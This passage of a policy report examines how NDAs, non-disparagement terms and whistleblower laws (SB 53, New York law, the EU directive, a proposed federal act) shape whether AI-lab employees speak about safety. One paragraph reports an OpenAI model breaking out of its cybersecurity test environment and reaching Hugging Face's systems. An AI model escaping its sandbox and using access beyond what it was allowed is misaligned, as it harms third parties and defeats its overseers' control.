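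At OpenAI, at least one recent departure suggests that the change was real. Andrew Ho left in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher and posted within a day that the frontier labs were overvalued. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho held about $700,000 in shares, which he could not sell until OpenAI went public and a further "lock-up" period passed. Under the old agreement, that post might have put all of it at risk. Ho worried that the shares would fall in value, but he described no threat to take them away. His complaint was about money rather than safety, and companies may react differently to a former employee who accuses them of endangering the public. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also criticised the company openly after they left.

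Ho advised former colleagues to sell their shares in a tender offer if they could. A private company that chooses who may take part in these offers still has some power over former employees. That power ends once the company is listed on a stock market and any lock-up has expired, because former employees can then sell without its permission.

Someone who leaves before any equity has vested has no vested equity to lose. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, and its equity starts to vest after six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He gave up only unvested equity, as people who resign before vesting normally do, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity he already owned. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he was financially independent of Anthropic but not of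 OpenAI.

### What an NDA still forbids

An NDA stays in force after a company drops its non-disparagement terms. The hypothetical statements below show what each contract forbids a person who signed both from saying.

| Statement by a former employee | Would a typical NDA forbid it? | Would a broad non-disparagement agreement forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Its published safety plan is reckless." | No | Yes |
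| "It skipped a safety test last March", learned at work and never made public | Yes | Yes |
| "Its unreleased model is excellent at chemistry." | Yes | No |
| "I wouldn't trust its managers with this technology." | Usually not, if it reveals nothing confidential | Yes |

The second statement is the most useful to a regulator or reporter because they can check it. When OpenAI stopped enforcing its non-disparagement terms, former staff became free to make the first and fourth statements but not the second. In the earlier formula, their freedom to speak rose from almost zero to the share of their knowledge that their NDAs didn't cover.

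In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former lab employees published an open letter. OpenAI had promised weeks earlier not to enforce its ban on criticism, and Kokotajlo accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build AI that matches human abilities. But Sherwood News found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories said confidentiality agreements limited what they could say. They may also have had little more to reveal, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right as long as the agreements stand.

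OpenAI acknowledges that its NDAs can have this effect. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, it wrote that confidentiality clauses could affect "some forms of public disclosure", but that they make exceptions for reports inside the company and to regulators. It also claimed to protect employees who go to outsiders when internal channels fail. In its question, the institute gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of such outsiders, but in its explanation OpenAI named only government agencies that enforce laws or regulations. That description doesn't cover newspapers or, on an ordinary reading, parliamentary committees. A former employee who wanted to tell either of them about a skipped safety test would need legal protection or OpenAI's permission.

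## What protection do the law and company policies give to people who speak?

The United States has many narrow whistleblower laws for private companies rather than a single general one, and most protect workers only when they report that someone has broken the law. American law would probably protect an employee who told a regulator that her lab had lied to investors, but it might not protect her if she warned that the lab was about to legally release a model that could get people killed.

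*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap in legal protection with a recent incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from punishing an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

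Federal employees are better protected than lab employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers them when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A safety researcher who leaves a federal institute for a lab loses that protection.

### Limits on what a contract may forbid

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, prohibits impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. A company breaks this rule, Rule 21F-17, by imposing an agreement that would stop them from reporting, even if it never enforces the agreement. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

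In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. They also objected that its non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC does not normally disclose whether it is investigating a complaint.

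The rule covers only reports of possible securities violations, which limits its use for AI safety. If a lab tells investors that its model passed a test it never ran, it may be committing fraud, and an employee can report that. A lab that describes the danger honestly and releases the model anyway gives the SEC little to investigate. Once a lab is publicly traded, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff from retaliation for reporting shareholder fraud, but it has the same limit.

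US labour law restricts severance terms for a different reason, which is to let workers discuss their pay and conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law by merely offering severance in return for broad promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. The ruling did not protect supervisors or managers, who include many of the people who know most about a lab's decisions. The board also tends to reverse such rulings when the presidency changes hands, so a departing researcher would be unwise to rely on this one without legal advice.

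Rules against imposing sweeping nondisclosure agreements matter even when no court would enforce the agreements. In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that such agreements still discourage reports because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) is the first state law written for frontier labs that protects some reports of danger as well as of crime. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

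It protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" if it comes from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

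- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The employee can take the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The law does not define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts, but a journalist does not.

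LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises several of these limits. It is unclear whether "covered employee" means a few people on a safety team or everyone who works on information security. A risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, and neither does a large cyberattack that a human directs. The law doesn't cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models, and it doesn't mention former employees.

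Legislators added some of these limits late. Early drafts covered all employees and contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested, recommended legal safe harbours for third-party evaluators as well as whistleblower protection, but SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation.

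SB 53 may be more useful in a less obvious way, by creating new violations for employees to report. California already protected every employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, a manager, or a public body holding an inquiry, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under SB 53, a large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that skips a safety test promised in its framework therefore breaks the law, which might not have been true a year earlier. Any of its employees, including those who are not "covered", is protected in reporting the violation to the attorney general.

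This protection depends on what the company promised. Staff at a lab with a vague framework have less to report. SB 53 also lets a lab change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that reporting was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The labour commissioner's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. LawAI expects employees' lawsuits to be a greater deterrent than the fine, because employees can win damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the remedies ambiguous and predicts lengthy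 litigation over what relief is available.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" for her belief to win a retaliation claim. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if her identity leaked and the company retaliated.

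### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. For whistleblowers, the state's general labour law matters more. It covers employees, former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the activity causing it is legal. According to LawAI, a significant danger to one person can be enough. Workers may report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress and state legislatures, but must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first. This is probably the best state law for someone who wants to warn lawmakers about a legal but dangerous product, although most frontier lab staff work in California.

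The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation through their own work. SB 53 has no similar provision for relatives, which LawAI thinks could deter people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

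The directive still requires a breach, but its definition of one includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An employee could therefore argue that a reckless release is a failure to reduce those risks, though courts have yet to settle how far this argument goes. The directive applies through member states' national laws, so a researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against a Californian employer.

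| Law | Who may report | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | No | Managers, government agencies, public inquiries |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Yes | Supervisors, public bodies including legislatures |
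| EU directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, shareholders and others | Only if it defeats a rule's purpose | Employer, authorities, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes, if the employer failed to respond appropriately | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action since. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The defence bill was still unfinished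 in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with one from a Senate committee.

The Act would protect someone who reports a substantial and specific danger from AI to a regulator, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also stop a company from enforcing an NDA against that report or forcing the dispute into private arbitration. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back and twice their lost pay. The route to Congress matters most for this report because a former employee could tell a committee about a confidential test result and remain protected.

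Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act argue that lawmakers can't respond to risks they never hear about. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill. According to the same document, restrictive NDAs and severance agreements discourage reports to the government.

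The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from its supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to a clause that protects reports of danger only if the employer has failed "to appropriately respond". The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could hold a meeting, write a memo and argue that the whistleblower had no protection. There is a reasonable case for some such clause, since it gives a company a chance to fix a problem before its confidential information gets out. But the employee has to decide whether to speak before a court has ruled on whether the response was appropriate.

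Another difficulty is that courts have disagreed about whether back pay includes unvested equity, and the bill does not settle the question. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, around half of it in equity. For an engineer at that median who loses a year's pay to retaliation, double back pay would be about $557,000 if a court counts only salary and about $1.1 million if it also counts equity. Many staff also hold work visas that depend on their employer, and the bill does not address retaliation through immigration status.

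The bill would also leave out some independent evaluators. An evaluator at a nonprofit may test a lab's model under a partnership without being the lab's employee or contractor. If she reported that the lab had published only the flattering results, the bill would not clearly protect her. Sayidali and colleagues add that a lab can respond to an unwelcome finding by cutting off a tester's access. They also want Congress to ban agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC does, because the bill as written helps only after someone has spoken.

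Gitau and colleagues write partly for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger protection. They propose changes to the law that would cost labs considerably more, including fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, as well as prison terms for some managers who retaliate. A company might fairly object that "substantial and specific danger" is hard to judge for a new technology, and that an employee who is wrong could expose trade secrets or details useful to an attacker. The bill limits this risk by protecting only disclosures made to officials or to people inside the company.

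Whistleblower protection has had wide support but has not been a top demand. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders about AI legislation. The coalition said whistleblower protection deserved Congress's attention but did not include it in its minimum requirements, which were binding safety standards, independent audits and respect for state laws.

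Federal legislation could decide how much of SB 53 survives. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By 4 December opinion had shifted, and none of the three main frontier AI bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would displace stronger state laws. None of the three has passed.

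### What the Right to Warn letter asked companies to do

The open letter of June 2024 was an attempt to get from companies what the law did not provide. Its 13 signatories were current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of them, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous, and four of those still worked there. They asked the labs to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not ban criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
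2. They should provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They should let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. They should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met the first demand on paper by dropping or narrowing their non-disparagement terms, though OpenAI's promise about equity did not mention access to tender offers. They have only partly met the second. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In its scaling policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. SB 53 has since made an internal channel compulsory for the largest developers, but it does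 not require them to let staff consult an independent organisation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers a partial substitute, Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information.

The third and fourth demands treat confidential information differently, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's promise meets the fourth. Anthropic's promise not to stop people from raising safety concerns in public fits the third, but it does not release anyone from an NDA. OpenAI's assurance about staff who go outside the company when internal channels fail mentioned only government agencies.

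A lab has good reason to resist the fourth principle, because it would have to trust each employee to judge when the other channels had failed, and a mistaken disclosure could help someone steal or misuse a model. The signatories answered that companies could avoid such disclosures by building channels that worked. Even a lab that accepted all four principles could withdraw them later, and an employee who had already spoken would have to argue in court that the old policy was a binding promise.

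### Telling the press

Almost none of the protection described so far applies to a conversation with a journalist. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not stop a private company from firing someone for giving an interview. It also does not cancel an NDA. Gitau and colleagues call protection for direct disclosures to the public unprecedented in the United States. That is nearly true for company staff, but government employees have had some protection of this kind. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to take marshals off certain flights.

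The EU directive goes further by protecting people who speak publicly after reporting to the authorities and getting no appropriate action, normally within three months. They may go public at once if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt similar conditions.

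People sometimes go to the press without protection. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk being sued for breaking an NDA. He revealed how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles, and his disclosures led to a series of federal inquiries. If the legal system relies on people willing to take that risk, those who come forward will be unusually brave or have little to lose.

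Employees' reports to officials can reach the public, but only slowly, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from January 2027 must publish an anonymised summary each year. A legislator could therefore learn of a danger from an insider while reporters and outside experts did not know of it.

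### A researcher who fears a lawful release

Imagine a researcher in San Francisco who trains models to write better code. She becomes convinced that her lab's next model will help criminals shut down hospital computers, and she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such an attack will kill about 30 people within a year. The lab has run every test it promised and described the results accurately. Its managers have heard her objections and decided that the benefits outweigh the risk.

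California's general law does not protect her because she has no violation to report. SB 53 does not protect her either, because she is probably not a covered employee, 30 deaths is below its threshold, and a human would be directing the attack. If she worked in New York, she could take her concern to a legislator, though her employer might dispute whether a one-in-five chance is a "specific" danger. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let her go to Congress, but the lab would argue that it had responded appropriately by hearing her out.

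Suppose an employee who is worried about a danger to hospitals discovers that her lab skipped one of the tests in its published framework. The danger is the same, but in California she can report the broken promise to the attorney general and sue if the lab retaliates. A good lawyer might therefore advise her to look for breaches of the framework instead of arguing about the danger to hospitals.

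If she can't find a promise that the company broke, she could still resign and write that the release is reckless. But her NDA would keep her from publishing the test results that convinced her, so readers would have to decide how much to trust her without seeing them.

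## Why do employees stay silent when no contract forbids them to speak?

An NDA leaves a lab employee free to call her company reckless, yet many people who think so never say it in public. Some of them have also signed a non-disparagement clause. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London office told the Washington Post about a sweeping clause of this kind that many had accepted as a condition of employment. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined a discussion group about it, and that one said even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people". According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google answered that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but staff are still asking it to change the old ones. The clause is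 hard to reconcile with what DeepMind appears to have told the Future of Life Institute, that it used no terms that could deter safety disclosures.

Where no such clause exists, something else must explain the silence. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the usual starting point.

### Leaving and complaining

Hirschman began with an organisation that is getting worse. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of change, which he called voice. Managers learn about the decline from falling sales and membership when people exit, and from complaints when they use voice. Exit takes little effort but leaves managers without an explanation of what went wrong. Voice can provide one, but it takes the speaker's time and may lose them goodwill. As Hirschman (2008) noted in *Exit and voice*, the two are not mutually exclusive. A person can complain,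 leave and go on complaining.

The book grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway, which stayed inefficient even though trucks competed for its freight. Hirschman concluded that the competition had made matters worse. The customers who would have complained loudest switched to trucks, and the railway could survive their loss because the state covered its deficits. He saw a similar danger for public schools when the parents who care most about quality can afford private ones.

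Loyal members stay and complain for longer. But managers will listen more closely to a loyal member if they believe that the member might eventually leave and would be missed. Being able to leave easily therefore makes people less inclined to complain, but makes their complaints more effective.

Threatening to quit also becomes less effective the more often an employee does it. *Why I left Google DeepMind* says that losing Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would be a disaster for the company. It says Google still had contracts connected with US immigration enforcement, which Dean had spoken out about, partly because even a chief scientist can't constantly get his way by threatening to quit. Most researchers have far less leverage than Dean.

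### The official dissenter

Hirschman also wanted to know why American officials who doubted the Vietnam War had stayed in their jobs. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, he described how the administration tamed its doubters by giving them the role of official dissenter. Colleagues knew what the dissenter would say, so they could hear him out without thinking hard about his objections, then carry on. President Johnson is said to have greeted one such aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The arrangement let the dissenter feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues feel that they had considered both sides.

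A safety researcher can end up in the same role. If she has opposed ten releases in a row, her managers learn almost nothing when she opposes the eleventh, even if that model is the dangerous one. They can still truthfully tell a legislator that they listened to a critic. She could make her objections more informative by supporting the releases she thinks are safe, or by stating in advance which test result would make her resign.

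Public warnings can become predictable too. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people took this for either a gaffe or fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). At Google DeepMind, the executive Lila Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". Labs evidently tolerate a good deal of general talk about AI. An employee's objection to a particular decision by their own managers is harder for a lab to accept, and the public would learn more from it.

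### A danger that resigning doesn't escape

Someone who stops buying a bad brand of coffee no longer has to drink it, but Hirschman pointed out that other organisations produce "public evils", which still harm people after they leave. An official who resigned over the war was still a citizen of the country fighting it, and a researcher who thinks her lab may cause a global catastrophe will be no safer after quitting. Her real choice is whether to object from inside the lab or outside it.

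Hirschman saw a trap in which members of a worsening organisation may feel a growing duty to stay and prevent the worst. He thought people usually reason this way to excuse opportunism, but he reluctantly conceded that they could be right when the organisation is capable of harm on the largest scale.

A small formula shows what the argument depends on:

value of staying = *H* × (*p*<sub>in</sub> − *p*<sub>out</sub>) + *B*

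*H* is the size of the harm, *p*<sub>in</sub> is the researcher's chance of preventing it from inside the lab, *p*<sub>out</sub> is her chance from outside, and *B* is the value she places on pay, colleagues and interesting work. Suppose that *H* is 1,000, *B* is 1, and her chance is actually 0.002 higher outside. The net value of staying is then 1,000 × (−0.002) + 1 = −1, so she should go. If she overestimates *p*<sub>in</sub> by 0.003, she calculates +2 and stays.

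Nobody can measure a chance of two in a thousand, and every benefit included in *B* gives her a motive to guess high. A greater danger makes the choice between working inside and outside the lab matter more, but it doesn't by itself favor staying.

### Who stays, who leaves quietly and who protests

If Hirschman is right, we should expect people with good offers elsewhere and little attachment to a lab to leave early and say little. We should expect loyal employees to complain internally, wait, and leave once they have given up on being heard. Public protest should come mainly from people who believe the danger will still affect them after they leave and who no longer want much from the company.

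OpenAI in 2024 fits Hirschman's account reasonably well. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, more general AI remained by August. He said those who left had not coordinated and were "sort of individually giving up". Their departures look like Hirschman's drain of the most concerned. Kokotajlo himself acted as a loyalist, staying until April 2024 although he was already thinking of leaving before the crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. He later wished he had gone sooner, but still thought he had learned useful things and probably made a positive difference.

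A Google DeepMind researcher also complained internally before going public. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the researcher's article for the news site Transformer, describes a 25-page proposal the researcher drafted for contract terms and oversight on military use of Google's AI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff. After more junior colleagues reviewed it, the senior staff never replied. Google then signed a Pentagon deal without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the researcher resigned and went public. Hirschman had assumed that firms and governments would heed the people agitating for change, according to *Listen Closely*, a Public Books retrospective on his book's fiftieth anniversary.

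Hirschman may also have overrated what managers learn from departures. The civic-studies scholar Peter Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, objects that managers can count the people leaving without finding out why they left, and that some are glad to see their most troublesome people go. Kokotajlo could only guess at his colleagues' reasons. After the leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned in May 2024, the company dissolved the team. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left in October, it also broke up his AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI had meanwhile shown some attention to safety by setting up a safety committee and putting a professor who studies AI security on its board, but the departures did not lead it to restore the teams.

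The theory fits worst when a researcher leaves one lab for another, as Jan Leike and John Schulman did when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Coxon later made the same move. In an ordinary market, a customer who leaves punishes a bad firm and rewards a better one. Hirschman knew that this can fail, and the blog Waggish summarizes his worry that the easily dissatisfied "ping-pong between equally bad options" while those who stay don't complain.

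If the danger comes from the race between labs, a researcher's move from another lab to Anthropic only changes which competitor benefits from their skill. Someone who thinks Anthropic is much safer would call the move a contribution to safety. Either way, the public does not gain an independent expert, and any criticism the researcher makes of the old lab now sounds like a rival's complaint.

### Shares, jobs and friends

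A company that has promised never to take back vested equity can still dismiss someone before the rest vests. According to the self-reported figures mentioned earlier, a typical Anthropic engineer earns nearly $280,000 a year in equity. If she is dismissed with two years of a grant still to vest, she loses about $560,000. A rival may replace much of that with its own grant if it hires her, so leaving quietly for a rival can cost her far less than protesting.

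Money is not decisive for everyone. According to Fortune, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that his staff were refusing $100 million offers from Meta. But he had an interest in saying so, and staff who expected Anthropic's shares to rise sharply could also have refused for financial reasons.

The wish to be hired again probably discourages criticism more in this field than in most, because so few companies train the most capable models. If a researcher publicly attacks one of them, the others may worry that she would attack them too. Nobody seems to have measured how often labs turn down critics, but fear of rejection could keep researchers quiet even if labs never do. Leaving for a nonprofit doesn't entirely remove the pressure, because third-party evaluators need the labs to give them access.

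Kokotajlo still had friends working on safety at OpenAI, and publicly calling a company's safety work inadequate means partly judging the people who do it. For a 2003 study, the management scholars Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in other workplaces. The employees most often said they kept quiet because they feared others would see them negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. They were talking about raising problems with a boss, and criticizing a company in a newspaper puts more at risk.

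Employees can reduce the risk of speaking out by doing so as a group. In December 2026, DeepMind's London staff were preparing to vote on a union that would bargain for 1,200 people, in part over the right to refuse work on ethical grounds. Even so, the two supporters who explained the plan in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) would not give their names.

### Belief in the mission and fear of worse rivals

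Some employees are silent because they think the company is right. Kokotajlo suspected that working at a lab strongly influences this belief. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view there depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so it is unsurprising if staff conclude that humanity would benefit from their own company winning the race. Hirschman made a related point about groups that are hard to join: members who gave up a lot to get in may be slow to notice that something is wrong, because noticing would mean they had given it up for nothing. Once they do notice, he expected them to become unusually active critics.

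An employee might also agree with every criticism of her lab but keep quiet because she thinks its competitors are worse. Speaking out could drive customers and recruits to a company that takes less care. This worry should be strongest at a lab whose staff consider it the most responsible, so that lab may receive less public criticism from its employees than it deserves.

If employees stay silent because they fear helping rivals, they should be more willing to support limits on every lab than to attack their own. The podcast host Liron Shapira quotes a prominent OpenAI employee who wrote that he would "likely press that magic button" if it could bring about a coordinated global slowdown. This is consistent with that fear, but it is only one post, and an employee risks little by supporting a slowdown that nobody has yet organised.

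### Company review of publications

Researchers at the labs generally need approval to publish. Labs have sound reasons for this, since a paper can reveal a method to competitors or a weakness to attackers. In 2025, people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind alleged that their companies were also holding back results for being unflattering.

Tom Cunningham, who studied AI's effects on the economy at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish, and went to METR. At least one colleague left around the same time. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED report, says his internal farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become more cautious about publishing on harms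 such as lost jobs and preferred good news, such as a finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the chief economist who manages OpenAI's economic research reports to the head of global affairs, an executive known for damage control.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring the chief economist, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading developer it was also "expected to take agency for the outcomes". The expansion doesn't really answer the complaint, because a company can do more research and still hold back unflattering results. Suppose a team has five flattering findings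 and five unflattering ones, and its reviewers approve all the flattering ones but only two of the others. Five of the seven published findings (71%) are then flattering, even though every paper may be accurate.

Brundage gave a milder account when he left in 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. Review can have this effect without anyone meaning to censor. If five reviewers each have their own concerns and each stop one paper in ten, only 59% of papers get past all of them (0.9<sup>5</sup>). Kokotajlo alleged something closer to deliberate censorship, telling Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what was fit to publish.

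Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described its publication restrictions to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals and that certain papers had to wait six months. Managers blocked other papers entirely. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad and, in some cases, papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, which might have looked hostile. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some left because of it.

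DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but said it still shared a great deal of research and had to balance this against its competitive interests. Competition is a good explanation for secrecy about how Gemini works, but it hardly justifies withholding evidence that Gemini performs worse than a rival, which customers and regulators would want to know. Nicholas Carlini complained under his own name about approvals at DeepMind, though he could also have been one of the seven.

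Most witnesses at both companies are anonymous, and outsiders cannot count papers that were never published. Some papers are never written, because a researcher who expects a refusal will choose another subject. Reporting lines may affect whether researchers expect a refusal. Google has since decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind into global affairs, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes concern that the team will lose access and independence.

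### Telling silence from agreement

What people say after leaving a lab doesn't necessarily show what they thought while they worked there. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who ran communications at DeepMind, warned after he left that the world was heading for disaster. "It's crystal clear to me now: there is no plan," he wrote in an essay quoted by City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings*. The word "now" doesn't settle whether he held this view at DeepMind and kept quiet about it or only reached it later.

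Timing can help show whether someone held a view before voicing it. On 14 September 2026, within days of Coxon's resignation, a former DeepMind researcher warned that AI could "kill all humans", according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). People rarely form such an opinion in a week, so Coxon had probably made an existing one easier to express. Documents written at the time are stronger evidence. Cunningham's farewell message shows that he objected before he left, although the public learned of the message only because someone told a reporter.

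Confidential interviews could reach current employees. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether labs follow their own safety frameworks. It lists self-censorship by employees as an obstacle, but also cites research suggesting that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

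| Evidence | If silent staff agree with the company | If they are holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews | Similar to their public statements | More critical |
| Internal messages written at the time | Support for the decision | Objections |
| Public statements after the company drops a restriction | Little change | More criticism |

Google changed its contracts for new hires only, which makes it possible to test whether the old clause kept employees quiet. If DeepMind staff who joined just after the change criticise the company more than those who joined just before it, the clause probably did. If both groups say equally little, they may agree with the company, or other pressures may be enough to keep them quiet.

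A survey could help narrow down why employees stay silent, even if they don't trust a promise of anonymity. In a "list experiment", half of them see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus a fifth, such as "My company takes risks it shouldn't." Suppose all 1,200 people in an office take part, and the averages are 2.1 and 2.5. The difference of 0.4 means that about 40% agree with the fifth statement, though no individual has revealed whether they do. If a typical answer is about one statement away from the average, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points. If only 2% of the office had said the same thing in public, the other 38% would be silent for some reason other than agreement with the company.

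## How far can employees criticise a lab while they still work there?

Some lab employees speak in public. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few smaller companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Willison noted that it had 1,324 by early August.

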